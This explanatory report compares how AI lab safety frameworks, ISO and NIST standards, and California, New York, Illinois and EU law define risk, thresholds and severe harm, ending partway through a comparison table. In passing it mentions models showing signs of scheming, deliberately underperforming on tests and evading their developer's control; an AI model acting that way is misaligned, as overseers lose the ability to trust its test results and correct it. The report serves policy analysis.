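# Shared safety vocabularies across AI labs and regulators, and where they break down

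## The documents that use these terms, and the basic concepts

Frontier AI is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Since 2023, the companies that build these models, technical standards bodies and several legislatures have written documents on how developers should judge and limit the dangers. These documents share a small vocabulary: risk, dangerous capability, threshold, mitigation and incident. The same term often has different meanings in different documents.

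OpenAI defines "severe harm" differently in two of its own documents. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous models, the term means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published a year later to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, uses the term to include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. These figures closely follow California's law. A cyberattack that killed nobody and cost $5 billion would count as severe harm under the second document but fall far short of the threshold in the first.

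### Three kinds of document

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does about the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the oldest of these. Standards bodies publish voluntary consensus standards. Legislatures pass laws, sometimes with a code of practice that explains how to comply. The main documents stood as follows in December 2026.

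| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Anthropic, by its own choice | 3.4 (July 2026) |
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | OpenAI, by its own choice | 2 (April 2025), rewrite under way |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, by its own choice | 3.0 (September 2025) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | Experts from national standards bodies | Organisations that adopt them | 2023 |
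| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, the US standards agency | Nobody; voluntary guidance | 1.0 (January 2023) |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Providers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | Duties for these models since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, at the Commission's invitation | Companies that sign | July 2025 |
| SB 53 | California legislature | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones | In force since January 2026 |
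| RAISE Act | New York legislature | Large frontier developers | Signed December 2025, in effect from January 2027 |
| Illinois frontier AI law | Illinois legislature | Frontier developers | 2026 |

The version column matters because companies revise their wording often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the fifth the company issued in 2026 alone. Version 3.0, issued in February, changed the logic of the whole policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations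 unilaterally. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

Anthropic also keeps its own definitions separate from the law's. A footnote to the policy gives "catastrophic risk" its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves California's numerical definition to other documents. The main one is its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, published in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both maintain two sets of definitions now, one they chose and one written to comply with a statute. When OpenAI (2026) announced its legal document in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and the newer document an application of the relevant parts.

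OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon be replaced. The current version sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards ready before deploying it. A model at the Critical level opens a qualitatively new route to severe harm, and safeguards are also required during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described this evidence and a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On the same day, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a new framework was on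 the way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model under the existing framework. No replacement seems to have come out since, so version 2 is still the text to compare.

Google DeepMind organises its framework around Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum ability a model would need to do so. There are separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes excerpts from this framework and eleven other company policies, which differ widely in design. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of threat scenarios.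 Microsoft uses qualitative descriptions to grade each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. Amazon sets a single threshold per domain, and xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

Consensus standards are less tied to particular models. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what an AI management system should contain, such as assigned responsibilities and regular review, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. NIST's framework covers similar topics for all types of AI system. None of them defines the point at which a frontier model becomes too dangerous to release. OpenAI describes its governance framework as "informed by" ISO 42001 and the NIST framework, which is a fair description of their influence, since they shape the company's practices and the structure of its framework but leave it to set its own thresholds.

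At least at the start, the influence ran mostly from companies to laws. GovAI credits company frameworks with serving as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to define "risk tiers" for each systemic risk (the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models). The tiers must be based on model capabilities, must be measurable, and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were already doing something close to this. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

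### The Seoul commitments and the word "threshold"

The idea of a threshold that triggers action is older than any of the laws. METR proposed it in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first policy based on it that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies committed to the idea by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set out "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system", if not adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable".

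The Seoul commitments ask each company to set thresholds at which risk becomes intolerable. Most later documents kept the word "threshold" but dropped "intolerable". The commitments let companies base their thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, so the twenty companies that signed can each define the word differently. Most chose capabilities, which are easier to test than whether a risk is intolerable. Anthropic added a formal "Capability Threshold" to its policy in October 2024, five months after the summit, but the summit shouldn't get credit for that change because the company was already tying safeguards to levels of ability.

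By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a policy. METR checked each policy for nine elements, and the counts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* are the best available picture of what the companies share. All twelve policies include mitigations at deployment, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updates. All except Naver's cover the security of model weights, the files of learned numbers that someone would need to steal to run a copy of the model. Nine have capability thresholds; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. Nine state when or how often the company will run evaluations, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Eight set conditions for halting development, and seven say the company intends to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

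The policies all agree on the elements that demand the least of companies, but agree less on those that might stop a product or make a test harder to pass. The weaker agreement on testing is the most worrying, because if a company does not try hard to bring out what a model can do, outsiders learn little from its finding that the model is below a threshold.

The counts also somewhat overstate how much the policies agree, because METR recorded whether an element was present, not whether two companies meant the same thing by it. METR counts both Cohere and Amazon as having deployment mitigations, but Cohere's address malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, while Amazon's address weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. One entry is also out of date. METR read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which set firm conditions for halting. Under version 3.4, Anthropic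 commits to delay only in certain competitive situations, for example when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause in others.

### Capability, risk and evaluation

A capability is something a model can do, on its own or for a person who uses it. Severity is how bad a harm would be, in deaths, injuries, money or disruption, and likelihood is how probable the harm is. Risk combines severity and likelihood, so a capability is not in itself a risk. A model that can write a working cyberweapon may still add little danger if its developer secures the weights and blocks such requests. OpenAI separates capability from risk in its Preparedness Framework. It first measures what a model can do, then judges how likely severe harm is in actual deployment, given the safeguards. The two steps are linked by a threat model, which describes how a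 model's capability could lead to harm.

A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may be a set of exam questions, a simulated network to break into, or a trial in which novices attempt a laboratory task with and without the model's help. Since nobody can ethically test whether a model helps to build a real weapon, evaluators use substitute tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that a low score on some of its evaluations can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. The company treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, and its final decision is a "holistic judgment" that also draws on expert opinion and outside testing.

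Anthropic moved in the same direction in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. This was reasonable because fixed tests quickly become outdated. But it also means that two companies with the same written threshold could look at the same scores and reach different conclusions.

### Three degrees of agreement

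Two documents may use the same term but mean different things by it, and "critical" is the clearest example. For OpenAI, Critical is the higher of two levels, and under version 2 of its framework the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Amazon calls all of its thresholds critical, and when a model crosses one, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards", according to the excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Readers therefore learn little from a news report that a model has "gone critical" unless they know which company's definition applies.

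Documents can also share a definition but require different responses. For biological weapons, the top tier in the OpenAI governance framework repeats the Critical threshold of the Preparedness Framework word for word: a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the full engineering of a biological threat without human help. Under the Preparedness Framework, reaching this threshold halts development. Under the governance framework, OpenAI instead weighs the risk that remains after safeguards and withholds the model if that risk exceeds an acceptable level.

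A definition may even be unclear about what counts as meeting it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, which differ because doubling the effort does not necessarily double the results. Anthropic chose the rate of progress in version 3.1, then revised the threshold again in July, saying that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

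The deepest agreement is on operational meaning, which covers both the test for whether a term applies and what must be done if it does. Two parties agree at this level when they would examine the same model, reach the same answer and face the same duty. Even a law that applies to every developer may not create this agreement. SB 53 requires large developers to write down, publish and comply with their thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it lets each developer decide where those thresholds lie.

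## Risk: how standards bodies and company frameworks define it

Standards bodies define risk in two main ways. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO's *Risk management — Vocabulary* (2021), the final draft of a glossary for the field, notes that the effect can be positive as well as negative. Safety standards use a narrower definition. ISO 14971, which covers medical devices, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm".

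The definitions differ mainly in whose losses count. ISO 31000 covers risks to organisations. Suppose an AI company releases a model that helps a stranger poison a city's water supply. Under ISO 31000, the company would consider how the attack might affect its own objectives, such as revenue or reputation. Under the medical definition, it would estimate how likely the attack was and how many people it would hurt. The two calculations become similar if the company counts public safety among its objectives, so safety regulators can use the broad definition too. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk*, a glossary entry on safety management, repeats ISO's wording and notes that people often express risk as a combination of an event's consequences and likelihood.

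European officials wanted the narrower definition for AI. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre argued that standards for the Act must address harm to individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. It said that existing international work focused on the objectives of organisations using AI, which is a fundamentally different task. CEN and CENELEC, the bodies that write most European standards, followed this advice. Their draft standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and its scope excludes risks faced by organisations.

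*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies' frameworks with international standards and found that the frameworks tend not to define risk. OpenAI refers to "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, and Microsoft seems to rely on the same idea. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, defines risks in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* as undesirable outcomes that may arise from a model's behaviour or capabilities. By that definition, a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help is a risk whether its probability is one in ten or one in a billion. So when two companies call a risk low, one may mean that the harm is unlikely, and the other that its model adds little to what people can already do.

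### Five steps from criteria to treatment

Standards bodies divide risk management into steps that are broadly the same under either definition. A maker of insulin pumps, for example, first sets criteria, such as the rate of dangerous overdoses it will accept. It then identifies what could cause one, perhaps a software fault or a misleading display. Next it analyses how likely and how harmful each cause is, and evaluates the results by comparing them with its criteria. If the risk is too high, the company treats it, perhaps by capping the dose, and evaluates it again.

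Ziosi and colleagues went through these steps for the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative led the work, with 23 authors from universities, think tanks and standards organisations. They read only published documents and acknowledge that companies may do more internally. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks. The table summarises the comparison.

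| Step | What ISO means by it | Usual counterpart in a company framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | The terms by which an organisation judges how much a risk matters | Capability thresholds, or outcomes in Meta's case |
| Risk identification | Finding, recognising and describing risks | A list of risks chosen in advance |
| Risk analysis | Understanding a risk and determining its level | Model evaluations, with some threat modelling |
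| Risk evaluation | Comparing the results of the analysis with the criteria | Checking whether a model has reached a threshold |
| Risk treatment | Changing the risk | Mitigations, also called safeguards |

The gap is widest for risk criteria. The aviation industry limits catastrophic failures, meaning those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to fewer than one per billion flight hours, and regulators can check a design against that number. AI companies' thresholds mostly describe scenarios, such as a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. An outsider reading a company's framework can ask whether a model fits the description, but cannot tell how often the company would tolerate the harm that might follow.

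Scenarios are also hard to compare. Ziosi and colleagues could not establish whether the levels within one framework represent equal risk, so a model at the top level for cyberattacks may be more or less dangerous than one at the top level for biology. Companies rarely explain why they drew a line where they did. Anthropic was among the most explicit. It said it had loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. This explains why there are levels but does little to justify where each one begins.

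ISO describes a process for identifying risks and leaves the list of risks to the organisation. Companies tend to start from a list, which usually includes cyberattacks, AI research and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's tests are similar but do not require a risk to be measurable. OpenAI's measurability requirement suits a policy that depends on testing, but it could exclude a danger only because nobody has yet found a way to measure it.

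A fixed list can also become outdated quickly. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, when GPT-4 was its latest public model. Just over a year later, Pistillo (2025) pointed out in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* that OpenAI's newer models had shown signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, and that the framework did not cover this. Companies use methods that could reveal new dangers, such as red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. But Ziosi and colleagues found that companies also use red-teaming to test safeguards, and seldom specify which purpose an exercise serves.

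Risk analysis should produce an estimate of likelihood and severity. In company frameworks it consists mainly of model evaluations, and the frameworks do not explain how to get from a test score to an estimate of real-world harm. If a model answers 70% of a set of virology questions correctly, a company still needs other information to judge how likely an attack is, such as how many people would attempt one and what else they would need. ISO does not require companies to calculate this probability, which they often say is impossible. It allows an organisation to determine likelihood "objectively or subjectively, qualitatively or quantitatively", so a company could meet this standard by writing that an attack is very unlikely and giving its reasons.

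Company frameworks are ahead of the standards in setting triggers for deeper analysis. Microsoft first looks for early signs of a dangerous capability and runs deeper tests only if it finds them, and Anthropic also began with a preliminary assessment. Ziosi and colleagues found few such triggers in general risk management standards. However, ISO 14971 is stricter about reusing results. A manufacturer that relies on the analysis of a similar device must systematically examine how the differences could affect safety. Meta uses comparable models to decide which tests to run, but it is unclear whether it examines the differences in the same way.

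"Evaluation" is the most confusing term in the sequence. AI developers use it to mean testing a model, which ISO treats as part of risk analysis. ISO uses "risk evaluation" for the later step, when an organisation decides whether a risk is acceptable. A company that says it has "completed its evaluations" may therefore mean only that it has run the tests, while a reader trained in ISO standards might think it has judged the risk acceptable.

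The frameworks do contain the kind of decisions ISO describes. Under Meta's thresholds, the company stops development, withholds the model, or releases it. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises writers of safety standards, recommends evaluating risk before and after mitigations, as Microsoft does. Anthropic's newer Risk Reports weigh a model's benefits against its risks, which is closer to ISO's meaning than a simple check against a capability threshold.

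Standards bodies and companies agree most on risk treatment, although they use different words for it. An organisation can remove the source of a risk, make harm less likely or limit the consequences. Guide 51 ranks inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. For a language model, safe design might mean leaving dangerous material out of the training data, while a filter on its answers would be a guard. Companies' lists of safeguards are much more specific to AI than anything in ISO/IEC 23894, and include measures such as staged release. The companies' plans for applying these safeguards are less detailed, though Ziosi and colleagues single out OpenAI for explaining how it selects safeguards and decides whether they are sufficient.

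### Scores for the company frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI measured how far twelve companies' policies fall short of practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores.

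Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The paper calls its benchmark aspirational, so low totals are not very surprising. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by borrowing from their competitors, but the remaining 46 points are for commitments that no company has fully made.

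The marks were especially low for risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Several companies did reasonably well at describing in words what they want to prevent. Meta earned 75% on that criterion for listing catastrophic outcomes in each domain, and xAI earned 50% for a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Google DeepMind earned only 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase.

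No company combined severity with probability. OpenAI received only 10% on this criterion because it quantifies severe harm but does not state what probability of that harm it would accept. Its definition is consistent with accepting a yearly chance of one in 100 or one in a million. Magic, a smaller developer, also received 10% for partly quantifying severe harm, as did Meta for expressing a hope that the field would learn to quantify risks and benefits.

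Some companies rate likelihood elsewhere in their frameworks. Cohere, despite ranking last, grades the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high. NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times "observability". Neither company ties these ratings to detailed scenarios of how a catastrophe might happen. Cohere's task is probably easier because it focuses on harms with past cases to learn from, such as insecure code and discrimination.

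The scores also support the criticism of fixed lists. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for a process to find kinds of risk not already on its list.

There are several reasons to treat the totals with some caution. SaferAI took its criteria from a risk management framework that its own staff had proposed. Siméon Campos, the lead author of that framework, is also an author of both the scoring study and the Oxford comparison, so the two are not independent. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Rankings also depend heavily on what the assessors count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) slightly above Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, which covers more than written policies, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has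 since replaced.

These problems affect the finding that probabilities are missing much less than they affect the totals. Anyone can check that finding by looking in the twelve documents for a probability of severe harm that the company says it would accept.

### Attempts at a common glossary

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, has tried to standardise the names of tests. Its taxonomy of December 2024 separates maximal capability evaluations from safeguard evaluations. In the first, testers use every available tool, including further training, to find the most a model can do without safeguards. In the second, they test the model with its safeguards in place, mainly by varying the prompts. If a model gave useful answers to 80% of dangerous questions without safeguards and 2% with them, a company could report either figure as its "safety evaluation", so separate names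 are an improvement. The Forum also defines uplift studies, which compare people who have access to a model with a control group who do not.

The taxonomy does not specify which tests a company must run or what result would be too dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum published a second taxonomy for biology, which sorts tests by method and subject, and added one for safeguards against biological misuse in July 2025. All three have "preliminary" in their titles. The Forum's *Publications* page lists no final version among its issue briefs up to July 2026, though the Forum has moved on to subjects such as AI agents and incident reporting.

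NIST's voluntary framework defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which may be positive or negative. The definition allows for good outcomes, as ISO 31000 does, and keeps the two components of the safety definition. NIST groups risk management work under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), so a company that follows both NIST and ISO has to translate between two sets of names. The framework did not specify which measurements to use. Pistillo notes that NIST later listed measurement methods and metrics among the matters "urgently needed and ready for standardization".

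ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published their basic AI glossary, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022, before it was clear how important generative models would become. A draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), adds terms for generative AI and an entry for "AI model", defined only as a model used in an AI system. Public consultation on the amendment ended in November 2025, and the Slovenian standards institute's catalogue entry, SIST's *Informacijska tehnologija* (2025), lists it as unpublished. ISO and IEC had already registered a second amendment that October. The glossary cannot provide an agreed meaning for "dangerous capability" or "frontier model" while the definition of "AI model" is still unsettled.

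ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management*, adapts ISO 31000 to AI and follows its structure, so it also treats risk as something an organisation faces. The 2023 edition is still current, but ISO is revising ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines*, and the third edition reached the committee draft stage in January 2026. CEN and CENELEC also have a draft that would adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, as a European standard.

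European standards work has gone furthest towards legal force. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with those requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first such standard for the AI Act in July 2026. It covers quality management by providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

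The European standard that would define risk, prEN 18228, is further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in October 2025 the two bodies decided to speed up their AI standards by skipping the final vote on any draft that passed its consultation. Even so, prEN 18228 reached consultation only in 2026, and the German consultation, listed in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ran until 11 November. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and its preamble lists the late standards among the reasons.

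Even a finished prEN 18228 would leave companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. The draft from CEN and CENELEC requires a provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable level. Two providers could therefore follow the same standard, use the same definition of risk and still accept different levels of it.

The standard would not apply directly to frontier models either. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC left out the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, although the standards should cover high-risk systems that contain such a model as a component. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying standards for the models so it can test the Code of Practice first. For now, the EU's most precise definition of risk applies to high-risk systems such as hiring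 tools, while the developers of the most capable models follow a code that lets each company propose its own risk tiers.

### Models without a single use

Companies criticized for ignoring established standards can reasonably reply that those standards assume a product with a known use. In prEN 18228, risk identification begins with the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider has specified, including its context and conditions, and then moves to reasonably foreseeable misuse. The maker of a tool that ranks job applications can do this easily, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every context in advance, because customers use it to write software, ask about their symptoms and run businesses. Carnegie Endowment (2024) treated general-purpose systems as a separate problem for this reason, in addition to the difficulty of writing precise standards for any new technology.

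Aviation's number is also hard to copy because a language model has no single use. Flight hours are a natural unit of exposure, and engineers have long records of how parts fail. Language models have no obvious equivalent. A rate per query would count a request for a recipe and a request for help with a pathogen as the same exposure, and a rate per year would depend on how many people used the model and for what. The catastrophes that concern companies most have also never happened, so companies have no record to estimate their frequency from.

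Ziosi and colleagues accept that it is unclear how developers should define scope and context for general-purpose models, but they suggest ways to narrow the problem. When a company uses a model internally, which can itself create severe risks, it knows the context. For outside use, it can learn about the context from customer contracts and from monitoring after release.

The reply is convincing about risk identification and the precision of any estimate, but it is a much weaker defence of undefined terms and missing tolerances. A company can decide what chance of a thousand deaths it would accept without knowing every use of its model, because a tolerance concerns the outcome, not how it happens. Companies also already choose a few foreseeable misuses, such as biological attacks, and build threat models that supply much of the context the standards require. Estimating the likelihood of each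 misuse would still be hard, and later work on expected harm tries to do it, but outsiders would learn more from a rough range with reasons than from a scenario alone.

Speed is a separate difficulty, because an ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop, whereas Anthropic now revises its policy every few months. Pistillo nevertheless wants standards bodies to define a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something highly dangerous. Companies would then test for the same skills and attach safeguards to them. Pistillo anticipates the objections that experts may disagree about which skills lead to catastrophe and that the list would need frequent updates. In response, Pistillo proposes starting with whatever experts already agree on, letting companies settle a first version through the Frontier Model Forum, and having ISO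 or a national body refine it later.

This route has a precedent in SERT, a method for measuring the energy efficiency of servers that an industry consortium developed and an ISO/IEC standard later incorporated. But engineers can measure a server's electricity use directly, and they have no comparable instrument for measuring how close a model is to enabling a catastrophe. Companies could therefore agree on a list of skills and still disagree about how much risk each one represents.

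## Severe, catastrophic and systemic: how much harm counts

Labs and regulators have to decide which harms count before they can decide how much risk to accept. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", three American states regulate "catastrophic risk", and the European Union regulates "systemic risk". New York originally used "critical harm". The definitions differ on how large a harm must be, whether it has to happen in one incident, what kinds of damage count and how the model has to contribute. They also differ on whether damage to rights or to society counts when nobody dies or loses property.

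### OpenAI's severe harm

OpenAI's footnote defining severe harm gives only rough magnitudes: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Read literally, that means at least 2,000 people or $200 billion. Economic damage is also a broad category. If a cyberattack blacked out a city for a month, the damage would include lost wages and sales as well as ruined equipment.

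The footnote sets no time limit and doesn't require a single incident, but the criteria OpenAI uses to choose which dangers to track include something like a time limit. Under the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, people must feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or have no feasible way to prevent it from then on. An engineered pandemic would qualify. If a model's bad medical advice killed a few people a week for years, the deaths could reach the thousands, but OpenAI might not track this danger because it could correct the model long before then.

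OpenAI currently tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also studies five less developed areas, such as nuclear threats and models that deliberately underperform on tests. None of the eight covers political manipulation.

### California's catastrophic risk and its copies

California's SB 53, which is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk much more precisely. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

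- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight excludes some attacks that kill many people. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients die, the attack would qualify only if the model also evaded someone's control, because the gang was supervising it. The same attack would clearly qualify if the model carried it out on its own. Help with a conventional bomb is not on the list, however many people the bomb kills.

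SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and from information that people can find in similar form without using a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data). When a model is part of larger software, harm from that software counts only if the model materially contributed to it. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in share value does not count as a loss.

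The law contains two definitions of catastrophic risk. The second, which applies to whistleblowers, uses the same numbers but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", a category with no minimum amount of training computation. An employee at a frontier developer could therefore have legal protection for reporting a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company has no duty to publish a risk assessment for that model.

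New York began with a different definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". The harm did not have to come from a single incident. The provision on autonomous conduct covered any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so a model that committed arson, which is not on California's list, could have met the definition if it did enough damage. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

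Hochul signed an amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the two states now use the same definition. The amendment roughly halved the casualty threshold, which on its own would have made the law stricter. But the law became less strict overall, because the amendment also added the single-incident condition, shortened the list of crimes and dropped the original act's most demanding rule, which prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

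Illinois followed in July with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has the same numbers, the same three routes to harm and the same exclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition as "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The three states now have a nearly common vocabulary for this one term.

### The EU's systemic risk

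The EU AI Act sets three conditions for systemic risk, none of which includes a casualty or dollar figure. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model to the companies that build products on it and then to their customers.

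Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, gives examples of systemic risk that include major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It adds that systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A slight bias in how a model assesses loan applicants might matter little at one bank but become systemic if most of Europe's banks used the model. Reach plays no such role in the American definitions, which require a single incident to meet the harm threshold by itself.

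The EU's Code of Practice makes this broad definition easier to apply. Signatories must always assess four "specified" risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation.

Besides these four, companies must look for other systemic risks that their models could pose. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the types they must consider include risks to fundamental rights and societal well-being.

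*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any state law. The EU's definition does cover a wider range of harms, but it is also harder to apply to a particular case. A company can easily tell whether 60 deaths exceeds a threshold of 50, but it has much less to go on when deciding whether they would have a "significant impact on the Union market".

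### Four events

Four hypothetical events show how much these differences matter. Because all the definitions concern risks, we ask whether a foreseeable danger of each event would count.

In the first event, terrorists make a nerve agent with expert-level help from a model, and a single attack kills 60 people and injures nobody else. In the second, a thousand unconnected poisoners get the same kind of help and kill three people each, 3,000 in total. In the third, a model acting without human oversight breaks into a company's network and steals trade secrets worth $2 billion. In the fourth, a political group uses a model to run a vast network of fake voters and changes the result of a national election, but nobody is hurt or loses property.

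| Definition | 60 deaths in one attack | 3,000 deaths in small incidents | $2 billion in trade secrets | Election manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe harm | No. The total is far below "thousands". | Yes on size, but the harm may be too gradual for OpenAI to track. | No. The loss is far below "hundreds of billions". | No. There are no casualties or economic damage. |
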